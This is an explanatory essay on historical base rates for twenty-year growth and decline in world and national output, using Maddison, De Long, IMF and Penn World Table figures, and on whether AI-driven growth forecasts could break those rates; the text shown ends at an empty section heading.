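# Historical base rates for twenty-year growth in world output, and whether AI could break them

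## What do a fourfold rise and a halving of world output mean, and what is a base rate?

World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the value of all the final goods and services that the world produces in a year. Economists estimate it by adding up every country's gross domestic product (GDP). It has grown by around 3% a year in recent decades, a pace at which it nearly doubles every twenty years. In the available estimates, it has never quadrupled in twenty years or halved. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given economists and forecasters a reason to take both outcomes seriously. In some models of a heavily automated economy, world output grows several times faster than it ever has, while some experts fear that AI could cause war, social collapse or human extinction.

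### What world output counts

Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, a page of long-run figures, defines GDP as the total value added by production in a country each year. Value added is a producer's sales minus what it paid other firms for materials and services. A baker who buys flour for $1 and sells the bread for $3 adds $2, because the flour was already counted at the mill. Exports and imports cancel out worldwide, so world output is the sum of all national GDPs.

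That sum can rise because the world produces more goods or because prices go up, and only the first counts as growth here. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in current prices at $132.7 trillion in 2018 and $210.3 trillion in 2025, a gain of 59%. The inflation-adjusted growth rates for the same seven years compound to about 23%, and most of the rest is inflation. If prices rose by a little under 4% a year and real output grew by 3.5%, nominal output would quadruple in twenty years without anything unusual happening in the economy. The fourfold and halving thresholds therefore apply to real output, valued at constant prices.

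National figures also have to be converted to one currency before they can be added up, either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP). Market exchange rates are the prices at which banks and traders swap currencies. PPP is the rate at which a sum of money would buy the same goods in both countries. Callen (2018), in *Purchasing Power Parity*, gives the example of a hamburger that costs £2 in London and $4 in New York, which implies a rate of two dollars to the pound. Market rates suit financial flows such as trade balances, but they are less suited to comparing production. Haircuts, rents and other things that aren't traded between countries tend to be cheaper in poor countries, so a market rate makes the same haircut count as less output there. Callen says the two rates differ by a factor of two to four for many developing countries. The IMF therefore gives two totals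 for 2025, $118.2 trillion at market rates and $210.3 trillion at PPP.

The choice between PPP and market exchange rates affects measured growth as well as size. PPP gives more weight to developing economies, which grew by 4.4% in 2025, compared with 1.9% for advanced economies. The IMF therefore puts world growth that year at 3.4% using PPP weights and 2.9% using market exchange rates. Over 2008–17 the averages were 3.3% and 2.4%, which over twenty years would multiply output by 1.9 and 1.6. The difference determines whether "doubling" fairly describes the recent past, but it is far too small to turn an ordinary period into a quadrupling or a halving.

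Converting at market exchange rates can also make world output appear to fall for reasons unrelated to production. *World GDP should not be falling* (Inklaar, 2015) discusses a year in which the IMF's nominal world total fell in dollars because of conversion at current exchange rates, even though the IMF expected both real growth and inflation to be positive. PPP figures avoid this problem but are harder to measure. Statisticians have to survey the prices of closely specified products in each country (about 1,000 products in some 147 countries in the 2003–06 round), and they estimate figures for the years between surveys and for countries that did not take part. Long historical series still generally use PPP. The Maddison Project Database, which goes back to the year 1 for some countries, uses international dollars at 2011 prices. An international dollar is a notional unit that buys what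 a US dollar buys in the United States.

Under either method, output excludes the cooking, cleaning and care that people do at home without pay. Free digital services count only indirectly, through the advertising or subscriptions that fund them. Output is also not a measure of welfare, because it doesn't account for who gets the income, or for health, leisure and safety. If AI supplies at almost no cost something that people now pay for, measured output might rise little even though people are much better off. In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some of the respondents who expected the fastest growth said that US GDP might stop being a relevant indicator in a radically changed world.

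World output is also a total, not an average per person. If the population stays constant, a fourfold rise in output means a fourfold rise in average income. Output could halve because everyone became half as productive or because half of humanity died.

### From yearly growth to a twenty-year multiple

The twenty-year multiple is output at the end of a twenty-year period divided by output at its start. If output grows at an average rate g, each year's output is (1 + g) times the last, and twenty such steps give

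multiple = (1 + g)^20

with g as a decimal, so that 3% is 0.03. To go the other way, take the twentieth root of the multiple and subtract 1.

| Average growth per year | Twenty-year multiple |
|---|---|
| −3.4% | 0.5 |
| 0% | 1 |
| 3% | 1.8 |
| 3.5% | 2 |
| 7.2% | 4 |
| 30% | about 190 |

The latest IMF figures for world growth, reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), are 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At any of these rates, output would nearly double in twenty years. To quadruple in that time, output would have to grow by 7.2% a year. The developing economies of Asia grew at that rate over 2008–17, according to the IMF, but the whole world would have to match it for twice as long. To halve, output would have to fall every year for twenty years by somewhat more than the 2.7% it fell in the 2020 pandemic, the nearest recent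 comparison.

Because growth compounds, we can compare the two thresholds by counting doublings and halvings. World output has recently about doubled over twenty years. A fourfold rise is one doubling above that and a halving of output is two halvings below it, so the fourfold rise is closer to recent growth. Average annual growth would have to rise by 3.7 percentage points to reach the upper threshold and fall by 6.9 to reach the lower. If output were flat instead, the halving would be closer, because a fourfold rise takes two doublings.

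The multiple depends only on output at the start and end of the period, not on the path between them. Suppose a catastrophe strikes in one year and output grows by 3% in each of the other nineteen. For the period to end at half its starting output, the catastrophe would have to destroy about 71% of output, whether it came early or late. A disaster that cut output by half and was followed by normal growth would be by far the worst on record, but it would not count as a halving over the twenty years.

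### Explosive growth and the forecasts about AI

Much of the debate about AI concerns growth far faster than a quadrupling in twenty years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as growth in GWP of more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. At 30% a year, an economy quadruples in a little over five years and reaches 190 times its original size after twenty. An argument that explosive growth is impossible may therefore not rule out a fourfold rise, which needs average growth of only 7.2% a year.

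Over twenty years, four years of 30% growth and sixteen of 3% would multiply output by 4.6, while one year of 30% and nineteen of 3% would multiply it by about 2.3. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), asks whether growth will reach 30% in any of the fifteen years after human-level AI arrives. The forecasters' estimate of 58% is conditional on that kind of AI being built, and it is not an estimate of the chance of a quadrupling, because a single year of 30% growth would be enough for a yes.

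*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen published forecasts of AI's effect on growth, which fall into two widely separated groups. Twelve put the extra growth at 2.8 percentage points a year or less, the lowest being the economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 points. Many of these twelve cover only the United States or Europe, and mostly the next ten years, but even 2.8 points on top of 3% world growth would multiply output by only about 3 over twenty years. The other two forecasts are much higher. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated full automation within twenty years and got growth of about 18% a year, which would multiply output by 27 if it lasted two decades. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, has world output growing by 30% a year by 2035 under its default settings, although its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not personally expect such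 growth that soon. A fourfold rise in twenty years would take roughly 4 points of extra growth, which is between the two groups.

The downside has been modelled less. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists put the chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%. Some named existential risk, societal collapse and war among the extreme outcomes that could follow. Others doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever had.

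### Base rates and the outside view

That last argument relies on a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of past cases judged comparable, called the reference class. For world output, the obvious reference class is past twenty-year periods, and the base rate of a quadrupling is the share of those periods in which output quadrupled.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the idea its modern form. Their 1977 report for the US defence research agency, *Intuitive Prediction*, separated two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information, or base-rate data, concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty, and called the neglect of distributional information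 "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction". Their main example was planning. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or freak weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one is high, and a planner who thinks through the steps of the job tends to miss this.

*Beware the 'inside view'* describes how Kahneman made this mistake himself in the 1970s, when he led a team writing a school textbook on decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer it would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and none of the rest had taken less than seven years, yet the expert's own guess a few minutes earlier had been in line with everyone else's. The book took another eight years.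 Kahneman treats the close match between the other teams' record and the outcome as a fluke, but he argues that their record gave the right order of magnitude while his team's own plan did not.

The inside view is now the name for reasoning from the particular causes in a case, and the outside view is the name for reasoning from the statistics of comparable cases. The 1977 report called them the internal and external approaches. The term "inside view" was in print by 1993, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo.

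A forecaster does not have to pick one. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of the reference class and moving towards the intuitive estimate only as far as such estimates have proved reliable:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the predictions are perfect. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and ρ is 0.6, so the corrected figure is 8,800. A forecaster who expected AI to bring growth of 12% a year, against an average of 3%, and who put ρ at 0.3, would correct the forecast to 5.7%, which would triple output in twenty years. The weak point is ρ, because nobody has a long record of such forecasts to calculate it from.

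The two psychologists acknowledged that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant base-rate data, and that their method will hardly ever predict a result beyond everything seen before. Both a quadrupling and a halving of world output would be such results. They answered that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the rare exceptions will raise many false alarms. This is a good defence of a cautious best guess, but it doesn't show that the exceptions have a negligible probability. The same report gives a reason to think people set such probabilities too low. When people stated ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, it typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. One cause was that experts assume normal conditions and leave out war or depression. Economic forecasts still make such assumptions. The IMF's October 2026 figures, The Korea Times reported, assume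 that tankers will be carrying oil and gas through the Strait of Hormuz again by March, and that demand for AI will cool.

Results also depend on the reference class. A broad class has more cases, but they have less in common with the one being forecast. For world output, the choice of class can reverse the forecast. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes as a reasonable inside view that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. That implies a twenty-year multiple of at most 1.6. His outside view comes from a model fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE or earlier, a period over which growth has sped up enormously. In that model, output goes to infinity, with 2047 as the median date.

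## How much has world output grown over past twenty-year periods?

Since 1820, world output has grown by a factor of about 1.1 to 2.6 over twenty-year periods. The slowest growth came in the early nineteenth century and the fastest in the boom after the Second World War. From 2005 to 2025, output grew by a factor of about 1.9. The figures for recent decades come from official statistics. Those for earlier periods are historians' reconstructions, and some are little better than informed guesses.

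### How economists build the record

The British economist Angus Maddison spent much of his career assembling estimates of output and population for as many countries and centuries as he could. Researchers at the University of Groningen and elsewhere continue his work as the Maddison Project. The latest release, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024), covers 169 countries and runs to 2022.

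Researchers first compare output per person across countries at PPP in a benchmark year, then work backwards and forwards from those levels using each country's own growth rates. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, noted that only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War, and that none of these estimates suited the purpose. For earlier years, historians piece output together from production censuses, tax records, trade figures, wages and prices. The Maddison researchers warn, in notes that Our World in Data reproduces, that no official statistics fully cover GDP before 1900, or before 1950 in regions such as sub-Saharan Africa.

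In a chapter for the OECD, Bolt and van Zanden grade the data for eight world regions on a scale from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (estimates from a range of proxies). For 1820, five regions get a 4 and the other three get a 3. By 1950, all eight get a 1, although the African figures remain comparatively weak after that.

The same chapter gives average output per person for the whole world in 1820, 1850, 1870, 1900 and 1920, then every ten years from 1940 to 2010, and in 2016. It gives no world average for the other decade years before 1940 because too many regions have no estimate. The table below multiplies these averages by world population to get total output, as Our World in Data does with the database. The population figures are Maddison's up to 1960 and the United Nations' from 1970. Maddison's world totals are for 1820, 1870, 1913, 1950 and 1973, so the populations for 1850, 1900,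 1920, 1940 and 1960 assume steady growth between those years.

| Period | Output | Population | Output per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–40 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.03 | average pace of 1820–50 |
| 1850–70 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.22 | estimates for both years |
| 1870–90 | 1.52 | 1.17 | 1.30 | average pace of 1870–1900 |
| 1900–20 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.01 | estimates for both years |
| 1920–40 | 1.68 | 1.20 | 1.40 | estimates for both years |
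| 1940–60 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 1.40 | estimates for both years |
| 1950–70 | 2.60 | 1.46 | 1.78 | estimates for both years |
| 1960–80 | 2.40 | 1.46 | 1.65 | estimates for both years |
| 1970–90 | 1.99 | 1.44 | 1.38 | estimates for both years |
| 1980–2000 | 1.90 | 1.39 | 1.37 | estimates for both years |
| 1990–2010 | 2.11 | 1.32 | 1.60 | estimates for both years |
| 2005–25 | 1.9 | 1.25 | 1.5 | IMF growth rates |

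Every figure is a twenty-year multiple, and the output column is the population column times the per-person column. Several periods overlap, so the twelve rows are not independent evidence.

The OECD chapter uses the 2020 release of the database, but the 2023 release changes little. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that output per person rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020 in the new release, or a factor of 13.7. Extending the chapter's figures from 2016 to 2020 with IMF growth rates gives a factor of about 12.9. Unless the 6% difference all fell in one twenty-year period, it would have little effect on growth in most of them.

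### The fastest, slowest and latest periods

World output grew fastest in the 1950s and 1960s. Maddison put average growth at 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, which compounds to a factor of 2.6 over twenty years. The newer estimates also give a factor of 2.6 for 1950–70, though they can't show whether a period starting in, say, 1952 was slightly faster. In Maddison's totals, output in 1973 was 3.0 times its 1950 level, so output could not have grown by more than that in any twenty-year period between those years unless it fell over the remaining three.

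Population growth accounted for about 40% of the growth in world output in 1950–70, measured in logarithms so that the contributions of population and output per person add up. Population growth has since slowed, from about 2% a year in the 1960s to 0.9% in 2023, according to Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*, which reproduces World Bank and United Nations figures. If population keeps growing at 0.9% a year for twenty years, it will rise by a factor of about 1.2, and output per person will have to rise by a factor of 3.3 for total output to quadruple. The largest rise in output per person in the table is a factor of 1.78.

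World output grew more slowly between 1820 and 1850 than in any period since, rising by about 0.5% a year, or by a factor of 1.11 over twenty years. It is uncertain how much growth came before 1850 and how much came after, because nobody has a firm world population figure for that year. From 1820 to 1870 as a whole, output grew by an average factor of about 1.2 every twenty years, in both the newer estimates and Maddison's.

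The slowest twentieth-century period in the table is 1900–20, which ends just after the First World War and during the Russian civil war. By 1920, output per person in Eastern Europe was half its 1900 level. World output still grew by a fifth, almost entirely because the population grew. Averages over longer periods hide this slump. Maddison's growth rates of 2.1% a year for 1870–1913 and 1.8% for 1913–50 would suggest growth of about a half over the same twenty years.

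World output grew by a factor of about 1.9 from 2005 to 2025, based on the IMF's yearly growth rates. Roughly a third of that growth came from population. The twenty-year factor will probably fall over the next two years, because 2006 and 2007, when the world economy grew by around 5.5% a year, will drop out of the period. On the IMF's October 2026 forecasts, the factor for 2007–27 would be about 1.85. Those forecasts already include the boom in AI investment. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* reported that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called the boom a key factor in keeping growth near 3%. So far the boom has helped to offset the damage from higher energy prices, and world growth remains within its usual range.

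### The centuries before 1820

Economists estimate output for most of history by multiplying population by an income close to subsistence, the minimum people need to survive. The reasoning comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that when incomes rose above that minimum, population would grow until incomes fell back. Hanson (2000) points out that if consumption per person hardly changes, a reasonable estimate of population is also a reasonable estimate of output. He thinks this works until about 1500, when output per person began to rise.

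Maddison's figures follow this pattern. Subsistence in his units is between $350 and $400 a year at 1990 prices. His estimates of average world output per person are about $445 in the year 1, $436 in 1000, $566 in 1500 and $667 in 1820. Total output grew almost sevenfold over those eighteen centuries, but output per person rose by only half.

The other widely used long series, from the economist Bradford De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), goes back a million years. De Long took population figures from earlier work by the economist Michael Kremer and estimated income per person from a Malthusian relationship between income and population growth. This relationship let him fill the gap between 1500 and the first reliable output figures in the nineteenth century. The next table shows the average twenty-year multiple in both series.

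| Period | Maddison | De Long |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 1.003 | 1.013 |
| 1000–1500 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 1500–1600 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1600–1700 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 1700–1820 (De Long: 1700–1800) | 1.11 | 1.12 |

The two series give very different estimates of the size of the world economy. For the year 1, De Long puts output at $18.5 billion and Maddison puts it at $103 billion, both at 1990 prices. Their growth estimates are much closer, because an error that changes the start and end of a period by the same proportion doesn't affect the ratio between them. Further back, growth was close to zero. In De Long's series, world output rose by less than 40% over the five thousand years from 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

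This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both series depend on population estimates drawn from a small body of work. Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the period before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. De Long found that most long-run population estimates were close together, but one put the population around 5000 BCE at eight times the usual figure. Hanson says De Long's numbers for the period before 10,000 BCE go back to forty-year-old speculation.

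Newer research has also revised the estimates for China. Maddison assumed that income per person there stayed at $600 from 1300 to 1820, but two independent teams cited by Bolt and van Zanden have since found that it fell by about a third during the eighteenth century. Because China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820, applying this correction to Maddison's totals would raise world output in 1700 by about 11%. That would lower the average twenty-year growth multiple between 1700 and 1820 from 1.11 to 1.09.

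A bigger problem is that the estimates are so far apart in time. Maddison has no world total between the years 1 and 1000, and an average over a thousand years can't show how much output grew in any particular twenty. Some regions certainly had large swings. In Maddison's figures, output fell by 28% in China and by 19% in Western Europe between 1300 and 1400, and it nearly halved in Latin America between 1500 and 1600, after the European conquest. If all of China's fall had come within twenty years, its output multiple for those years would have been 0.72.

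It is still very unlikely that world output quadrupled in twenty years between two estimates and then fell back unrecorded. With incomes near subsistence, that would have required either population growth of about 7% a year, which is biologically impossible, or a fourfold rise in incomes that later disappeared and left no evidence. An unrecorded halving is harder to rule out, because a population can fall much faster than it can grow and may then have had centuries to recover before the next estimate. But to halve world output this way, a disaster would have had to kill about half of humanity. De Long's estimates, which are mostly 50 to 200 years apart over the last two thousand years, never fall by more than about 10% from one date to the next.

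### Could better measurement reveal a fourfold rise?

If world output quadrupled in any past twenty-year period, it was most likely 1950–70. Recorded output grew by a factor of 2.6 over that period, or 4.9% a year, whereas a factor of 4 would have required 7.2% a year. The recorded figure could be wrong for four main reasons: the prices used to compare countries, the choice between PPP and market exchange rates, gains in quality that the statistics miss, and errors in the estimates for 1950 or 1970.

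Economic historians have long argued over which prices to use. Maddison compared countries at 1990 prices. A price survey from 2011 is more accurate for the present, but projecting it back two centuries gives some strange results, such as making Iraq the richest country in the world in 1820. A third method, from the Penn World Tables database, uses every international price survey since 1950. Bolt and van Zanden tested all three against independent comparisons of income between pairs of countries in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The 1990 prices explained 65% of the variation in those comparisons, and each of the other methods about 57%. The 1990 prices also produced the fewest cases of countries with incomes too low for their people to survive.

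For this reason, Bolt and van Zanden (2024, *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*) kept the 1990 prices for most of history in the 2023 release and used the 2011 prices only after 1990. They also corrected the comparison between the United States and Britain before 1940, using a direct estimate for the early twentieth century.

None of these choices could make much difference to growth in 1950–70. Using a different year's prices changes each country's share of world output, but not its growth rate, so world growth must lie between the rates of the slowest and fastest countries. In Maddison's figures for 1950–73, every major region grew by between 4.0% and 5.4% a year except Japan, which grew by 9.3%. For world output to have quadrupled in twenty years at those rates, Japan would have needed more than a third of it at the start, rather than the 3% it had. The Penn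 World Tables method is an exception because it can also change a country's growth rate between price surveys, but a fourfold rise would still require an error of more than 2 percentage points a year across the whole world.

Market exchange rates, which give more weight to rich countries, generally make growth look slower. Worldometer's table of yearly World Bank figures, valued at 2015 exchange rates, covers 42 overlapping twenty-year periods, from 1962–82 to 2003–23. Output grew most in the first period, by a factor of 2.24, and least in 2000–20, which ends in the pandemic, by a factor of 1.71. Output at least doubled in only the first seven periods.

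| Period | Bolt and van Zanden (PPP) | IMF growth rates (PPP) | World Bank (market rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–90 | 1.99 | – | 1.98 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| 1990–2010 | 2.11 | 2.02 | 1.80 |
| 2003–23 | – | 2.00 | 1.79 |

The IMF column compounds yearly growth rates, mostly from an October 2019 edition that DBnomics' *World* (2022) republishes. The gap between growth at PPP and at market rates opened after 1990, when China and other developing economies were growing much faster than rich ones. So "output doubles every twenty years" is about right at PPP but somewhat overstates growth at market rates. Part of the difference between the two PPP columns for 1990–2010 comes from how Bolt and van Zanden adjusted growth in those years to link the 1990 and 2011 prices.

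Unmeasured quality could matter more. Statisticians try to separate price rises from improvements in the product, but they tend to miss part of the benefit of entirely new goods. Nobody in 1800 could buy antibiotics or a phone call at any price, so there is no natural way to value their arrival in constant dollars. The economist William Nordhaus argued that standard figures understate long-run growth for this reason. De Long's preferred series adjusts for this, and he also gives an unadjusted version, labelled "ex-Nordhaus". AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* studies the long-run pattern of growth using the unadjusted version, which leaves out the gains from a wider variety of goods.

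With the allowance, De Long's figures give a factor of 2.97 for 1950–70, the highest for any twenty-year period in these sources. That is about 5.6% growth a year, 0.7 percentage points more than in the Maddison figures. A fourfold rise would need an allowance more than three times as large. The size of the allowance is partly a matter of judgement, and someone who valued modern medicine or computing highly enough could choose a bigger one. But forecasts of world output refer to GDP as statisticians measure it, so the result would no longer measure what those forecasts predict. A bigger allowance would also raise the multiples for the other modern periods, so a fourfold rise would no longer be such a large break from the past. Other corrections would lower growth. For example, measured output rises by more than total production does when people move from unpaid work at home into paid jobs.

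The estimates themselves could still be wrong, but if the 1970 figure is right, the 1950 figure would have to be more than 50% too high for output to have quadrupled. By 1950 most of the world economy had official statistics. China was one of the largest uncertainties, and Bolt and van Zanden now use a reconstruction by the economist Harry Wu in which China has grown more slowly since 1952 than its government reported. Since China's present-day output is known, slower growth implies that it was richer in the 1950s, which lowers the factor by which world output grew. Even leaving China out of the 1950 total but keeping it in the 1970 total would raise that factor only from 2.6 to 2.7.

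The evidence that world output has not halved over any twenty-year period since 1820 is even stronger. The weakest period with world estimates at both ends is 1900–20. The same estimates put world output at about $3.6 trillion in 1900, at 2011 prices, and the output of Western Europe and the Western offshoots (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) at about $2.5 trillion in 1920. World output would therefore not have halved even if everyone outside those countries had produced nothing in 1920.

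## Have single countries quadrupled or halved their output in twenty years?

Since 1950, at least seventeen economies have quadrupled their output within twenty years, among them Japan, South Korea and China. Far fewer, including Iraq and Liberia, have ended a twenty-year period with less than half the output they had at the start.

### Economies that quadrupled

In 2008 the Commission on Growth and Development, a panel of policymakers and economists chaired by Michael Spence, listed thirteen economies that had grown by at least 7% a year for 25 years or more since 1950. They were Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. Growth of 7% a year doesn't quite quadruple output in twenty years, but most of the thirteen did better than that at their fastest.

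The next table shows the fastest twenty years for three of them. The figures come from the Penn World Table, as republished in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database of economic statistics. The series are *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Japan* and the matching ones for the Republic of Korea and China.

| Economy | Fastest twenty years | Multiple | Average growth per year |
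|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–70 | 5.9 | 9.3% |
| South Korea | 1968–88 | 6.8 | 10.0% |
| China | 1991–2011 | 4.5 | 7.8% |

At China's official growth rates, about 10% a year over the same two decades, output would have grown about sevenfold. The Maddison researchers also use lower rates. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains that this is partly because projecting the official rates backwards puts Chinese incomes in the early 1950s well below subsistence.

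The *KILM-GGDC Data set for Developing countries*, which uses figures from the Groningen centre, gives yearly output from 1950 to 2000 for 39 economies in Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Each economy has 31 overlapping twenty-year periods, for a total of 1,209. Output at least quadrupled in 208 of them, or 17%.

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan account for 109 of those 208 periods, and Singapore's output quadrupled in every one of its 31 periods. Seven Middle Eastern economies account for another 73. Latin America and Africa have one each, Brazil in 1956–76 and Côte d'Ivoire in 1958–78. Because the periods overlap, South Korea's 28 come from a single long boom. Of the 39 economies, 16 quadrupled their output at least once.

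The share for all countries would probably be lower than 17%, because the data set leaves out the rich ones. In Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, Germany's output rose by a factor of 3.6 and France's by 3.1 between 1950 and 1973. Neither country quadrupled its output, even though this was Western Europe's fastest period of growth and lasted three years longer than the twenty considered here.

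Oil explains several of the Middle Eastern cases. The United Arab Emirates' output grew twelvefold between 1960 and 1980, the highest multiple in the data set, but its population grew about tenfold as oil drew in migrants. Guyana, with fewer than a million people, is the latest example. It began pumping offshore oil at the end of 2019, and four years later the IMF (2023) reported that its economy had tripled. Growth averaged 47% a year over 2022–24, according to the IMF (2025), so Guyana quadrupled its output in about five years. Foreign companies supplied the rigs and expertise, and foreign buyers took the oil, but the rest of the economy still grew by 13% in 2024.

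### How long fast growth lasts

Most countries that grow very fast soon slow down. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) found that the correlation between a country's growth in output per person in one twenty-year period and its growth in the next was between 0.26 and 0.46. Between 1950–70 and 1990–2010, the correlation was 0.05, which is almost no relationship.

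This is regression to the mean. An unusually high growth rate partly reflects temporary causes, such as a favourable export market or a one-off reform, and when these pass, the rate falls back towards the average. In the paper's regressions, a country that grew 1 percentage point faster than average in one decade typically grew only 0.2 to 0.4 points faster in the next.

Pritchett and Summers also listed all 28 episodes in which output per person grew by more than 6% a year. With population growth of a little over 1%, that is about the pace needed to quadruple total output in twenty years. The median episode lasted nine years, barely above the eight-year minimum their method could recognise. Median growth in the period that followed was 2.1%, close to the world average. Only South Korea, Taiwan and China kept up such growth for twenty years or more. Other economies quadrupled their output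 with faster population growth, or with a burst of very fast growth between slower stretches.

The two economists used these regularities to predict that China's output per person would grow by 3.9% a year from 2013 to 2033, when many forecasters expected around 7%. How accurate the prediction has been so far depends on the data used. In the Penn World Table, China's total output grew by 3.7% a year between 2013 and 2019, less than half its earlier pace. The official growth rates for those years were between 6% and 7.5%.

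### Economies that halved

Halvings are much rarer. In the 39-economy data set, output ended below half its starting level in six of the 1,209 periods, or 0.5%, all in Iraq. Iraqi output fell by three quarters between 1979 and 1995, through the war with Iran, the Gulf War and international sanctions. It halved between 1990 and 1991 alone. By 1999 it had begun to recover but was still only 38% of its 1979 level. The exact figures are doubtful because the data set gives the same output for 1991 and 1992, and again for 1995 and 1996, which suggests that someone filled in missing values. The next worst case is Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where output in 2000 was 51% of its 1980 level.

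The data set omits some of the worst collapses. Liberia's output fell by about 90% between 1987 and 1995, mostly during a civil war, and in 2007 it was still less than half its 1987 level. Venezuela lost about three quarters of its output between 2013 and 2020 without fighting a war. It has recovered only a little since, and its output in 2025 was less than half its 2005 level.

In other countries, output fell by more than half and then partly recovered. After the Soviet Union broke up, output fell by about 60% in Ukraine over the 1990s and by about 70% in Georgia in four years. By 2010 both had recovered to roughly two thirds of their 1990 output, so neither counts as a halving over the twenty years.

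We would expect such recoveries if slumps are usually short. Pritchett and Summers found that slow growth persisted much less than fast growth. A country that grew 1 percentage point slower than average in one decade typically grew less than 0.1 points slower in the next, while one that grew 1 point faster typically still grew 0.4 points faster. But they left out Iraq, Liberia and three other countries at war, and the post-Soviet states had too few years of data, so their result describes ordinary bad decades better than collapses.

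### Why these rates do not carry over to the world

The 17% figure can't be used as the chance that world output will quadruple in the next twenty years, because most of the fast growers relied on something outside their borders. The Growth Commission found that all thirteen economies it studied had made full use of the world economy, by importing knowledge and selling to foreign customers. A country that is behind the leaders can buy machines that already work, license designs and send its students abroad. Exports also let its factories expand faster than its own people's incomes. The world as a whole has no other economy to copy, sell to or borrow from, and it can't take in migrants.

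The countries with the most advanced technology are in a similar position, because they have few others to copy, and they have grown slowly and steadily. Pritchett and Summers give the example of Denmark, where output per person grew by 1.9% a year around the start of the twentieth century. A forecast extending that rate to 2010 would have put income per person at $23,212 in 1990 prices. The actual figure was $23,513.

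Most of the world's people live in countries far behind the leaders, so average income could rise a long way without any new technology. World output per person is about $26,000 a year at PPP, compared with about $90,000 in the United States. If every country reached today's American level, world output would rise by a factor of about 3.5, and population growth of a fifth would take it past 4. Catching up could therefore quadruple world output in principle, but a country with a tenth of American income would have to raise output per person by 12% a year for twenty years, which is faster than South Korea or China ever managed for so long.

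Distance from the leaders also doesn't fully explain when growth slows. In Pritchett and Summers's estimates, fast growth was a stronger warning sign of a sharp slowdown than high income. A country with China's 2011 income had a 4.5% chance of being at or near a sharp slowdown in a given year if its growth was average, and a 14.4% chance if it was growing as fast as China. Raising the fast-growing country's income to $20,000, almost three times as high, added only about 1 percentage point.

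Adding countries together also averages out their booms and slumps. Suppose the world consists of ten economies that each produce 100. Over twenty years, two of them quadruple their output, one halves it and seven double it. World output rises from 1,000 to

(2 × 400) + (1 × 50) + (7 × 200) = 2,250

which is a multiple of 2.25. A fifth of the countries quadrupled their output and a tenth halved it, while the total did neither. If no economy can do better than quadruple, the total will quadruple only if all ten do so in the same twenty years. If each had a one-in-six chance, independent of the others, the chance of all ten succeeding together would be about 1 in 60 million.

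Real figures follow much the same pattern. Among the 39 economies in the Groningen data set, twenty-year multiples range from 0.36 for Iraq to 12 for the United Arab Emirates, but the multiple for their combined output stays between 2.5 and 2.9 in all 31 periods. Iraq's output fell by 62% between 1979 and 1999, but the total for the eight Middle Eastern economies, including Iraq, rose by half.

Even very large countries have limited influence on world output. Pritchett and Summers calculated that if output per person kept growing at its 2000s pace until 2033, by 9.7% a year in China and 6% in India, while everyone else's output grew by 2%, world output at market exchange rates would rise by a factor of 2.2 over the twenty years. If growth in the two countries fell back, as rapid growth usually does, the factor would be 1.6. The calculation doesn't include any extra growth elsewhere that faster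 growth in China and India might cause.

The one-in-60-million figure is valid only if the countries' fortunes are independent, but recessions and wars cross borders, and a new technology can spread to many countries at once. Averaging across countries shrinks the effect of a disaster in Iraq on world output, but it does little to offset a disaster or boom that all the large economies share. The national record is no guide to the probability of a common cause that strong, because none of its cases had one.

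### What the fast growers do show

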